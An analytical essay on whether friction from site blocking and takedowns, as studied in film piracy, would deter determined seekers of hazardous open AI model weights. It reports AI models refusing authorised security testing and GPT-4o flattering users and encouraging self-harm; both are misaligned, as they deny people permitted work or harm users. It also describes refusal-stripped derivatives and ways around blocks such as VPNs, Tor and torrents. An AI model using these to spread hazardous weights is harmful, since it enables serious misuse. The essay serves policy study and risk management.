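# Does friction that deters casual pirates also deter determined seekers of hazardous AI model weights?

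## What is being compared, and why does it matter who is deterred?

To reduce online piracy, courts can order a country's internet service providers to block sites that offer films and television programmes without permission. The films stay on the internet, but finding them takes more effort. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, found that British orders against many sites at once reduced piracy. One might infer that blocking would also reduce access to AI models that could help someone do serious harm.

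Friction has to deter different people in the two cases. A film studio gains from each casual pirate who gives up and subscribes, even if the most determined pirates carry on. With a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the determined few may be nearly the whole problem, so a measure that stops everyone else may achieve very little. The inference that friction would also work against the spread of model weights is still appealing, because a developer who has published a dangerous model has few other remedies.

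### Model weights and model hubs

An AI model runs on its weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training and stored in a file. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release advanced models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone with a copy of the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model in private and alter it, without needing anything further from the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Hazardous weights are those that could materially help a user cause serious harm, from sexual deepfakes to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

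With many well-known chatbots, by contrast, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send in requests, so the company can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month from a single site. If OpenAI stopped offering gpt-oss-120b, every existing copy would still work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open release as one-directional because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot undo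 the release.

People also make altered copies of models. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can stop it from refusing harmful requests. This produces a derivative model with its own weights. A repackaged copy is an existing model converted to a format that is easier to run, for instance on a laptop, without changing what the model will do.

People usually look for weights on a model hub, a website that hosts model files for download. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) treats uploading by outsiders as the key feature of such sites. Hugging Face, the best known, takes models of every type and held over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. Civitai specialises in image generation, and GitHub, a general site for sharing software, also hosts models. Visitors can search, read instructions, download with a click and, on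 some hubs, try a model in the browser without owning suitable hardware. Hugging Face has also offered a tool that lets customers train a model on their own data without writing code. Gorwa and Veale saw Hugging Face as a potential chokepoint for AI policy, but it is one mainly for people who need this help, because someone who already has the file, or knows a person who has it, can do without the hub.

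### Blocking, takedown and friction

When an internet provider blocks a site, it does not return the numerical address that a customer's browser needs when it looks up the site's domain name. The site stays online, and people in other countries can still reach it. Danaher and colleagues list three ways around such a block. Users may find the same material on another site that no court has blocked, visit a copy or relay of the blocked site under a new name, or subscribe to a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from abroad.

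A takedown removes a file, or a link to it, from one host. Visitors from every country lose access to that copy, but copies on other hosts and on private disks survive. Authorities sometimes seize a whole site's servers. This removes any films stored on them, but if the site only listed links, the films all stay in place.

For AI, the block and the takedown would work very differently. Blocking Hugging Face to hide a few dangerous models would also hide an enormous number of lawful ones from a country. A takedown on Hugging Face could remove a single model for the whole world, until somebody uploaded it again elsewhere. That would be an example of displacement, in which files or users move to another place that serves the same purpose.

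Both measures create friction, meaning they add time, effort, skill, money or risk to getting something without making it impossible. In research on Chinese censorship, Roberts (2017), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, distinguished friction from fear, which works through the threat of punishment, and from flooding, which buries unwelcome information under distractions. In her account, friction works like a tax. Anyone can still get the information by spending the time or money, and the people who do are those who want it badly and have the means.

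### Determination and capability

A casual seeker gives up or takes a substitute, legal or illicit, when access becomes a little harder, while a determined seeker keeps trying. These terms describe only motivation, not skill, staff or money. Phrases such as "motivated actor" and "sophisticated actor" tend to confuse motivation with capability.

A teenager might hear about a chatbot that refuses nothing and go looking for it. The link is dead, the next search result is a forum thread full of jargon, and he opens a game instead. He has little skill, but he gives up because he isn't interested enough to continue.

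A persistent amateur has a purpose, perhaps a grudge, and will spend several weekends on forums until someone points him to a copy. A block or takedown delays him by days. But even with the file, he may not be able to do what he wants, because he may be unable to fine-tune a model, pay for the hardware a very large one needs, or tell whether its laboratory instructions are correct.

A state laboratory has none of these difficulties. Its staff could have saved the file on the day of release. If they had not, they could find it, adapt it or conceivably train a replacement. The laboratory is a capable adversary, meaning a determined seeker who also has skill, money and staff, and an organised criminal group may be another. (Some capable people are casual seekers, of course, such as the engineer who could strip a model's refusals in an evening and has never cared to.)

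Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides a threat actor's capability into technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Only time horizon is close to determination, and even that is arguably more about how long a person can keep going than whether they will. Zhang also summarises a five-step scale of capability that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, drew up for people who might steal weights from a developer. The second-lowest step is a single person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Such a person could easily afford a VPN subscription, and three steps of the scale describe more capable attackers.

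Even a very determined amateur cannot pursue a model he has never heard of, so awareness comes before both determination and capability. *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), a review article, describes people's resistance to censorship as depending on their awareness of it, their incentives to seek information, and their resources for getting around the obstacle. For weights, the nearest counterpart of awareness is discoverability, or how easily someone who does not know where a file is can find it.

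### Three kinds of hazardous weights

Who seeks a model's weights depends on what the model does. Image models for sexual deepfakes have many users, and each use causes harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Every user who gives up means fewer images, so friction is useful even if it stops only casual seekers. But if a few heavy users make most of the images, stopping casual seekers reduces the number of images by less than their share of users.

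Casper and colleagues report thousands of language models stripped of their refusals. A novelist who wants to write a convincing murderer, a security researcher and a fraudster may all download the same model, and much of what they do with it will hurt nobody. A fall in downloads is therefore weak evidence by itself that friction has stopped dangerous users, because the people deterred could all be harmless.

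For models with strong cyber or biological capabilities, the users who matter are few, and the harm would be rare but severe. Developers disagree about who these users are. Zhang compared how the safety policies of twelve AI companies describe them. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the descriptions range from someone who is not an expert in the subject, in Amazon's policy, to a well-resourced group of highly skilled people, in Meta's. An obstacle that stops novices is useful if the danger is that the model would turn a novice into a competent weapon-maker, but it may be no use if the danger is an expert team.

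### Fewer users or less harm

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want a certain file, of whom 950 are casual seekers and 50 are determined. A takedown deters 60 per cent of the casual seekers and none of the determined ones, so the number of users falls by 570, or 57 per cent. If every user would do equal harm, harm also falls by 57 per cent. If a determined seeker would on average do 100 times as much harm as a casual one, harm falls by just under 10 per cent. If it is 1,000 times as much, harm falls by about 1 per cent.

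More generally, let group *g* contain *N*<sub>g</sub> seekers, let *d*<sub>g</sub> be the share of them who give up, and let *h*<sub>g</sub> be the harm to expect from each one who gets the file. Then

share of harm averted = Σ *N*<sub>g</sub>*d*<sub>g</sub>*h*<sub>g</sub> / Σ *N*<sub>g</sub>*h*<sub>g</sub>

Research on piracy can largely ignore *h*<sub>g</sub> because one new subscriber is worth about as much to a studio as another. For hazardous weights, *h*<sub>g</sub> can outweigh everything else in the formula, and download counts don't measure it. Preventing a small share of the expected harm may still justify a cheap measure, because 1 per cent of the expected toll of a catastrophe is a great deal.

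The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by over 100 experts, describes the removal of a model by hosting platforms as "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", but notes that motivated actors can still obtain copies stored or uploaded elsewhere.

One argument for modest friction is that some of the people it deters will be unskilled people who would have done harm with a ready-made tool. Friction might also slow the supply of such tools. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users need not modify a model themselves, because a skilled team can strip its safeguards and publish the derivative for them to download. If hubs refuse to host derivatives, the makers lose a convenient place to work and much of their audience, so they may produce fewer derivatives or produce them later. Finally, friction can make models harder to find. If no hub lists a model, some people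 who would have used it will never learn its name, and this could stop even a determined seeker who would not be stopped by a dead link.

The opposing claim is that all of this is irrelevant against capable adversaries, who are the ones who count for the gravest harms. Tse and colleagues give a reason to take this claim seriously for the largest models, which take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse already lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Many of the people friction deters could not have used the weights of these models anyway.

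Both sides can agree on how friction affects a teenager or a state laboratory. They disagree about whether there are enough persistent amateurs, close enough to doing real damage, for a missing download link or a month's delay to change the outcome.

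## Which pirates change their behaviour when sites are blocked?

British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in three waves. In 2012, the country's six largest providers, which together had 98 per cent of the market, blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site in Britain. They blocked 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. To see how people responded, Danaher and colleagues obtained browsing records from a company that pays volunteers to let it track their computer use.

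### Comparing light and heavy users

A simple count before and after each block would mislead, because Netflix arrived in Britain only in January 2012 and was growing anyway. The researchers asked instead whether the people who had used the blocked sites most also changed their habits most. Everyone faced the same block, but it took more away from someone who had visited 50 times a month than from someone who had visited once. In simplified form, their model is

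ln(*V*<sub>it</sub>) = *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b* · After<sub>t</sub> + *c* · *E*<sub>i</sub> · After<sub>t</sub>

Here *V*<sub>it</sub> is the expected number of visits by user *i* in month *t* to one type of site, such as paid streaming. The user's normal level is *a*<sub>i</sub>, the change common to all users after the block is *b*, and *E*<sub>i</sub> is how often the user visited the blocked sites beforehand. The researchers wanted to estimate *c*, which measures how the change after the block varies with those earlier visits. If *c* is 0.01, each extra earlier visit goes with a rise about 1 per cent larger. The method works only if heavy and light users of the blocked sites would have followed the same trend without the block, an assumption the researchers checked over the three months before each wave.

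For 2012 and 2013, the company released only averages for ten groups of users, sorted by how often they had visited the blocked sites. For 2014 it supplied records of 24,620 individuals.

Visits to the blocked sites fell by roughly 80 to 95 per cent each time, but what people did instead varied. After the Pirate Bay block, its users went to other torrent sites, where people download files from one another, and there was no lasting rise in their use of paid streaming. After the 2013 wave of blocks, people who had used the blocked sites visited paid streaming sites 8 per cent more than they otherwise would have. After the 2014 wave, the increase was 7 to 12 per cent, and the researchers estimate that this wave brought legal services 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers a month in Great Britain. The 2013 result is less certain because it depends on only ten groups, and under a stricter statistical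 test it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08).

Danaher and colleagues argue that blocking many sites had an effect that blocking one did not because a user who loses one site probably knows another, while a user who loses 19 has to find a replacement, learn how it works and decide whether it is safe. They also considered whether a large wave of blocks might frighten people by suggesting that the authorities had become serious about piracy. In Roberts's terms for censorship, that would be fear, not friction.

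The 2013 data give some reason to favour friction over fear as the explanation. Visits fell at cyberlockers, which store whole files, but not at torrent sites. Fear should have reduced both. Some of the blocked sites were lists of links to cyberlockers, so blocking them would have made those files harder to find without affecting torrents. This inference is a little shaky because heavier users were already turning to other torrent sites before the block.

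### Five groups of viewers

These averages do not show which people changed. A March 2018 manuscript of the same study contains an analysis by type of user that the published article leaves out. In it, Danaher and colleagues used k-means clustering to sort the 2014 panel into five groups of people with similar habits, measured by each person's visits to legal and pirate sites before the blocks. The manuscript counts 52 blocked sites and the article counts 53, but both versions seem to describe the same users, since the manuscript's groups add up to 24,620 people, the size of the article's panel.

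| Group | People | Earlier visits per person to blocked sites | Earlier visits per person to other pirate sites | Earlier visits per person to legal sites | Change in paid streaming per earlier visit to a blocked site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light viewers | 22,004 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 2.9 | +3.1% |
| Moderate viewers, mostly legal | 990 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 59.6 | +0.7% (not significant) |
| Heavy legal viewers | 161 | 4.1 | 19.4 | 218.6 | −0.7% (not significant) |
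| Heavy pirates | 1,314 | 28.2 | 122.3 | 9.3 | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Extreme pirates | 151 | 125.2 | 477.0 | 16.5 | −0.2% (not significant) |

The light viewers watched little online, legally or illegally. Only they increased their legal viewing by a statistically significant amount, about 3 per cent for each earlier visit to a blocked site. The result for free legal sites with advertising was almost identical. Danaher and colleagues conclude that blocking is most likely to change the behaviour of people who are not strongly committed to either legal or illegal viewing.

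The two groups of heavier pirates contain 1,465 people, about 6 per cent of the panel. They made about 65 per cent of all visits to the blocked sites, calculated by multiplying each group's size by its visits per person. Most of the piracy on these sites therefore came from people whose legal viewing did not measurably rise.

Most of the 22,004 light viewers, who made up the largest group, had never used the blocked sites, so they cannot be counted as reformed pirates. According to the published article, only 26.3 per cent of the panel had visited any of these sites before the courts blocked them. Even if the other groups contained as many non-visitors as possible, at least 70 per cent of the light viewers were non-visitors.

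The rates per visit also exaggerate the difference between light viewers and heavy pirates, because heavy pirates had visited the blocked sites many more times. By the same arithmetic, light viewers who had used a blocked site had visited at least four times on average, so at 3.1 per cent a visit, their paid streaming would have risen by roughly 13 per cent or more. Heavy pirates had averaged 28 visits, so at 0.1 per cent a visit, their paid streaming would have risen by about 3 per cent.

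The margin of error on that second figure runs from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 15 per cent. It is even wider for the extreme pirates, because only 70 of them were included in the estimate for paid streaming. The lack of a significant effect among heavy pirates therefore does not prove that they did not respond. Their response could have been about as large as that of the light viewers, although the best single estimate is much smaller.

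### Conflicting results for the heaviest users

An early draft of the study, which covered only the first two waves, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In it, Danaher and colleagues reported that the lightest users of the sites blocked in 2013 increased their visits to paid streaming by 3.5 per cent, and the heaviest by 23.6 per cent. The published article also states that heavier users of the blocked sites turned disproportionately to legal ones.

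Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of "heaviest". The draft ranked people by their visits to the 19 blocked sites alone, whereas the manuscript grouped them by everything they watched. The heaviest users in 2013 made about 52 visits a month to the blocked sites and about 15 to other pirate sites, so the blocks affected more than three-quarters of their recorded piracy. For the two groups of heavier pirates in 2014, the blocked sites accounted for only about a fifth, which left them plenty of other sites. This can't fully explain the conflict, because the light viewers of 2014 also lost only a small share of their pirate sites and still responded.

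The formula probably matters too. It uses a single value of *c* for everyone, so the predicted change grows with every earlier visit. If *c* is positive, the formula must give the heaviest users the largest percentage rise, even if the actual response levels off after the first few visits. The early draft probably got its figures of 3.5 and 23.6 per cent this way. The manuscript estimates *c* separately for each group, which avoids much of this problem but leaves few people in some groups.

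The raw averages in the published article nevertheless give the draft some support. In the heaviest group of 2013, paid streaming rose from 3.9 visits a month to 6.8, while in the lightest it rose from 2.0 to 2.1. In 2014, average paid streaming visits rose from 1.0 to 3.2 among the 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month, though the group is so small that a few enthusiastic new subscribers could account for the increase. Danaher and colleagues also found that, among people who had made no visits to paid services before the 2014 blocks, those who had used the blocked sites more were more likely to start.

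Some people who rely heavily on a particular pirate site will apparently pay for a legal service when they lose access to that site. The evidence is weaker for people who pirate heavily across many sites, who more closely resemble determined seekers of hazardous model weights.

### Did heavy pirates pirate less?

The cluster analysis measured only legal viewing, so it did not test whether heavy pirates who do not subscribe to Netflix still watch fewer pirated films after sites are blocked.

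The published article reports that among the 122 heaviest users in 2014, average monthly visits to all pirate sites, blocked and unblocked, fell from 264 to 78, or by 71 per cent. Among the 852 people who had made between 10 and 50 monthly visits to the blocked sites, the fall was 58 per cent. On these figures, friction had a large effect on the people who had seemed unaffected by it.

The true effect was probably a good deal smaller. Many people selected for being unusually active over three months will drop back towards their normal level whether or not sites are blocked. Heavy users were also already cutting down. In one check, Danaher and colleagues assumed that the blocks had happened earlier in the autumn, when nothing had in fact changed. Heavier users still reduced their visits to unblocked pirate sites, and the reduction per earlier visit was between half and two-thirds as large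 as in the real estimate. The researchers therefore make no claim about the size of the effect.

Visits are also an imperfect measure of piracy, because a user can download several films in one visit or none. Someone who finds access harder might visit less often but download more each time.

However much their visits fell, the heaviest users still made 78 a month, about 17 times the average for people who had barely used the blocked sites. Such persistence would matter more with hazardous weights, because someone who wants one particular file needs to succeed only once.

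### Who used a VPN?

If determination makes people pay for a way around a block, VPN use should rise most among the heaviest pirates.

After The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, VPN use rose largely among the people who had used the site most, Danaher and colleagues report in the manuscript. The published averages show the same pattern. Before the block, the heaviest users each visited The Pirate Bay about 231 times a month. Their visits to VPN sites rose from 0.6 a month to 1.7 after it, and their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Among the other nine groups, visits to VPN sites stayed level or fell in eight and rose by only 0.1 a month in the ninth.

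In 2013, VPN visits rose in the four heaviest groups, with the largest rise in the heaviest, from 0.1 to 0.7 a month. In 2014 the researchers found no significant rise, but the manuscript's estimate included only 599 people, so a modest change would have been hard to detect.

Even the 2012 finding is less certain than its significance in the main analysis suggests. Under a stricter test for small numbers of groups, Danaher and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.193, so chance alone could quite easily produce a rise this large. The counts may also understate VPN use, because someone who has installed a VPN need not return to the provider's website. The pattern fits the idea that determined people get around a block while others give up, but it comes mostly from one group in one wave.

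### How long the effects last and who paid for the research

Each British estimate covers only the first three months after a block. Users who have lost their usual sites could gradually find new ones, and determined users have the strongest reason to keep looking. Danaher told TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that longer studies are difficult because the number of people a tracking company can follow shrinks rapidly over time. The same article mentions a study of the German site Kino.to, which found that the effects of closing it were short-lived, and an Italian study of more than two dozen sites, which also found a relapse. The Italian study is more worrying for supporters of blocking because it suggests that acting against many sites at once does not guarantee a lasting change.

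The research centre at Carnegie Mellon University behind the British study takes unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, a film industry group that campaigns for site blocking around the world. TorrentFreak puts the total at several million dollars since 2012, with recent gifts of $1 million a year. The researchers say they work independently, and Danaher says the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. Some of their findings were also unwelcome to the industry, including that blocking the Pirate Bay did not increase legal viewing. Still, most of the evidence here about types of user comes from one group of researchers, and it would be more convincing if an independent team found the same results with another panel.

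The same researchers later repeated the study in India and Brazil, in a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. TorrentFreak reports that two waves of blocks in India increased visits to legal services by 8.1 and 3.1 per cent, with no significant shift to unblocked pirate sites. In Brazil, a block on 174 sites in July 2021 increased visits to paid streaming by 5.2 per cent but also sent people to other pirate sites.

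### Who moved to other pirate sites in Brazil?

In November 2015, Brazilian federal police raided the premises that housed the servers of MegafilmesHD, a Portuguese-language site with about 150,000 links to films and programmes and some 60 million visits a month. The site soon went offline, but the films stayed on the other hosts it had linked to.

Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users for three months before and three months after the raid that shut down MegafilmesHD. About 40 per cent of them had used the site. After the shutdown, those users visited other link sites 20 per cent more than they otherwise would have and spent 61 per cent more time there. They also visited Netflix 6 per cent more and spent 11 per cent more time on it. The move to other link sites weakened over the three months, possibly because people tried several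 replacements and then settled on a few.

The panel recorded sex, age, class, employment and place of residence, which the British data did not. Men moved to other link sites considerably more than women did. Professional-class users also moved more than others, and there was weaker evidence that residents of Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo did too. Unemployed people moved less to other pirate sites and added less time on Netflix. Students may have been slower to take up Netflix, but the evidence is weak. Age made no detectable difference.

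Danaher and colleagues suggest that educated people find it easier to find and learn to use a new pirate site, while income determines who can pay for a legal one. If they are right, the people who keep pirating are not necessarily the ones who want films most. A professional who finds a new site in ten minutes may care less than an unemployed person who searches all evening and fails. Anyone judging the two by their browsing records would mistake the professional's greater skill for greater determination.

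The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers did not directly measure education or income, so class, employment and city stand in for both. They tested eight characteristics against four outcomes each without adjusting for the number of tests, so one or two of the 32 results could easily appear significant by chance. The difference by class appeared in visits but not clearly in minutes. Only about 200 panel members were students and about 260 were unemployed, and many of them had probably never used MegafilmesHD. The results for women and for the unemployed are the best supported, because both appear in visits and in minutes spent on other link sites.

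### Did lawsuits reach people whom inconvenience did not?

Unlike site blocks, lawsuits threaten the viewer, so they might influence people who would put up with any amount of searching. In 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America began suing individuals who shared music online. According to *Lesson Spurned?*, an article on how music pirates reacted, the main goal was to teach the public that sharing was illegal and to deter users in general, more than to stop the people being sued.

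Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked 2,056 users of Kazaa, a network on which people copied music from one another's computers. They chose these users from the 6,000 most active, so even the less active people in the sample were hardly casual by ordinary standards. Sharing fell at first in response to lawsuits. People who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared fewer.

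The initial fall suggests that legal risk can deter at least some people with a strong habit. It does not show that legal risk deters people who have already resisted friction, because nobody first made Kazaa harder to use and then threatened the users who stayed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured sharing rather than downloading. Sharing exposed people to lawsuits, and a frightened user could stop sharing files but continue to download them.

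Other attempts to put legal pressure on individuals have had mixed results. A French law that allowed penalties for repeated infringement increased digital music sales by about 25 per cent, according to a review by Danaher and colleagues. A study of similar laws in six countries found no increase in cinema takings. Sweden made it easier for copyright holders to take pirates to court, and music sales rose by 36 per cent for six months, then returned to their old level after enforcement slackened.

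The lawsuits could reduce the number of people sharing files on Kazaa without frightening every heavy sharer. After people cut back, the remaining sharers still offered a wide selection of music.

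## What would have to hold for the piracy result to apply to weights?

Four conditions helped site blocking work against film piracy. Legal services offered much the same films, and the people who responded most clearly had weak viewing habits. Pirates faced the block each time they wanted a film, and the industry's losses grew roughly in line with the number of pirates. The British result applies to hazardous weights only to the extent that these conditions hold for them too.

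### An acceptable legal substitute

A viewer who loses a pirate site can subscribe to Netflix and watch something similar the same evening. Many people who download weights could switch just as easily. A company that wants to sort invoices on its own computers can choose from many harmless models, and if one disappeared from Hugging Face, the company would use another.

People with a harmful purpose have no such option, because lawful services refuse what they want. They may still find an illicit substitute. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) mentions hackers linked to foreign states who had used ChatGPT, a closed model. Someone had also used a closed model to make the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

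Some lawful users lack a substitute too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that commercial AI companies regularly refuse to help with authorised security testing, even when the tester has written permission from the system's owner. The firm considers running open weights locally the only reliable way to do that work at present. If a takedown removes the model a tester relies on, he has a good professional reason to look for another copy, which makes him a determined but harmless seeker.

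Policy could create more substitutes. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that leading American companies release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, they would get antitrust protection so they could cooperate on security. The proposal is meant to compete with Chinese models, but a steady supply of tested weights might also draw casual seekers away from hazardous ones, as Netflix drew casual pirates away from piracy. It would do little to divert anyone who wanted a model because it had failed the evaluation.

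### Weak motivation

Even hobbyists will sometimes go to some trouble to get weights. When Civitai tightened its rules on models that imitate real people in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites in case the site removed them. In the post, which Gorwa and Veale quote, the user said the models were for fan art and complained that saving the rest of the list would take days.

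A stalker or a vengeful former partner has a stronger motive and may need only enough photographs of the victim to fine-tune an image model. Civitai introduced a bounty system through which users can pay others to make a model of a particular real person, so someone who lacks the skill can hire a person who has it, perhaps for little money.

Causing the gravest harms takes strong motivation because getting the weights is an early and fairly easy step. NTIA pointed out that after designing a biological or chemical weapon, someone still has to physically produce it, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. The people friction deters most easily, such as those who give up at the first dead link, are probably among the least likely to have built a weapon.

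This reasoning is weaker for harms that take little effort beyond running the model. Making a sexual image of a classmate may take ten minutes and no planning, so a delay that outlasts the impulse could prevent it. Some cyberattacks may become similarly easy as models need less guidance from the user.

### One download or many

Suppose that friction makes 70 per cent of attempts fail. A viewer who tries once for each film loses 70 per cent of his viewing. Someone who wants a single file can try again the next day, on another site or through another person. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting the file in *n* attempts is

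1 − 0.7<sup>n</sup>

For ten attempts this is 97 per cent. Friction would have to defeat 93 per cent of attempts to reduce the chance of success for someone who tries ten times to 50 per cent, and about 99 per cent to reduce it to 10 per cent.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Someone who fails because they don't know how to use a torrent will fail on every torrent site. In the extreme case, 70 per cent of people always fail and the rest always succeed, so ten attempts are no better than one. Real attempts fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, probably closer to independence for people who learn from their failures or ask for help.

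A pirate also faces the delay again with each new film. If a block adds ten minutes to each search, someone who watches 100 films a year loses nearly 17 hours. Someone seeking weights loses the ten minutes only once, because no block or takedown affects him after he has downloaded them. The Civitai user who downloaded models before any removal avoided even that delay.

Successful seekers can also help others. If ten friends each try once and share whatever they find, the group has the same 97 per cent chance as one person who tries ten times. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a model the French company Mistral published as a torrent, so that no single host could stop people from sharing it.

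A closed model is much more like a film service in this respect, because users need access every time they use it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreigner. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

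Some users of open weights depend on continuing access. NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that this affects how well takedown requests work. Someone who has the weights but rents the computers needs the computer owner's cooperation each time he runs the model. He may also want the next version, or a derivative that nobody has made yet. He therefore faces friction repeatedly, though less often than someone who watches a pirated film every night.

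### Harm that grows with the number of users

The number of users can fall a lot while harm falls only a little, as the earlier example of 1,000 seekers showed. A fuller example shows which assumptions matter most.

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that 10,000 casual seekers and 50 determined ones want a hazardous model. Friction turns away 80 per cent of the casual seekers and 10 per cent of the determined ones, so the number of people who get the file falls by about 80 per cent, from 10,050 to 2,045. Each determined holder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a severe event, such as a deadly attack, and each casual holder has a 0.001 per cent chance.

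Without friction, the expected number of severe events is

(10,000 × 0.00001) + (50 × 0.01) = 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60

With friction, it is

(2,000 × 0.00001) + (45 × 0.01) = 0.02 + 0.45 = 0.47

The expected number of events therefore falls by about 22 per cent. If each holder acts independently, the chance of at least one event falls from about 45 to 38 per cent. If casual holders never cause severe events, the expected number falls by only 10 per cent, from 0.50 to 0.45.

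The result depends mainly on how dangerous a casual holder is compared with a determined one. In the table below, only the casual holder's chance of causing a severe event changes between rows.

| Chance per casual holder | Expected events without friction | Expected events with friction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.60 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 1.50 | 0.65 | 57% |
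| 0.1% | 10.50 | 2.45 | 77% |

The reduction in expected harm stays between 10 per cent, the share of determined seekers who give up, and 80 per cent, the share of casual seekers who do, whatever each group's chances of causing harm. In the original example, determined seekers are 0.5 per cent of all seekers but account for five-sixths of the expected harm. Turning away two more of them would avert as much harm as turning away all 2,000 remaining casual seekers.

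The second most important assumption is therefore that friction turns away 10 per cent of determined seekers. If it turned away none of them, the reduction would be 13 per cent. If it turned away 30 per cent, perhaps because some never heard of the model, the reduction would be 38 per cent. The share of casual seekers who give up, which the piracy studies measure best, matters much less. Raising it from 80 to 100 per cent would increase the reduction only from 22 to 25 per cent.

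Nobody knows the true chances, and they will differ between models. The top rows of the table are closer to the truth for a model that helps only experts, and the bottom rows are closer for a model used to make sexual deepfakes.

### What friction can do on a model hub

Hubs are reluctant to remove a model that has some good use, and Gorwa and Veale found that they generally prefer milder measures. A hub can switch off the demo that lets visitors try a model in the browser, or the button that sets it up on rented computers. It can also keep the model off its lists of popular downloads or require visitors to log in. In 2018 GitHub apparently let only logged-in users download a well-known face-swapping tool, and seems to have dropped the restriction a year later.

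Switching off a model's demonstration stops visitors who would have entered a harmful prompt on impulse. Gorwa and Veale accept that this may reduce harm from opportunism and single requests, but they consider it a fairly limited response because people can easily run the model elsewhere and many of the risks come from large-scale use. Anyone planning to produce thousands of images or messages would want their own copy.

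Hugging Face also lets uploaders require people to give contact details and agree to a contract before downloading a model. Hubs did not verify those details when Gorwa and Veale studied them, and the two suggest that the requirement might be mere "friction theatre". Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, had a stricter check. Only people whose email addresses were on an outside list of approved addresses could download it from the site. Such a list may deter people through fear as well as friction, since someone who has given their real name has more to lose. But a single approved person can pass the file to everyone else.

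Gates on model weights also have to separate users with good purposes from users with bad ones. Film blocks don't, because a studio doesn't need to know why someone wants to watch a film without paying. Hugging Face employees discussing a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan could not find a gate that would restrict it to research.

All these measures require a willing hub. Under the heading "The Bad Actor Problem", Gorwa and Veale consider hubs that do only what the law requires or refuse to moderate certain material at all. Civitai showed some of this attitude when an artist complained about a model that copied his style. Its staff emailed him that his complaint had led more users to make such models, and that the site would hold a contest with prizes for the best imitations.

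Governments and campaigners can pressure the companies such a hub depends on. If people reach it through an app store, Reddit or the chat service Discord, those platforms can cut it off. An independent website is harder to deal with, but it still needs technical suppliers, advertisers and payment companies. Gorwa and Veale imagine that such pressure could drive a malicious hub off the open web, so visitors would need Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations.

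That would probably stop many casual seekers. A determined seeker would install the Tor browser, which he has to do only once. If the hub could no longer take payments, the makers of derivative models would lose income as well as their audience.

### Would only outlaws have the weights?

In July 2026 a public dispute arose over who loses access when governments restrict weights. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even sceptics rated it close to the best public models of early 2026. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model without permission, a practice known as distillation, and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that China was apparently considering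 its own export restrictions.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published a letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend and Anthropic did not. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

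The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

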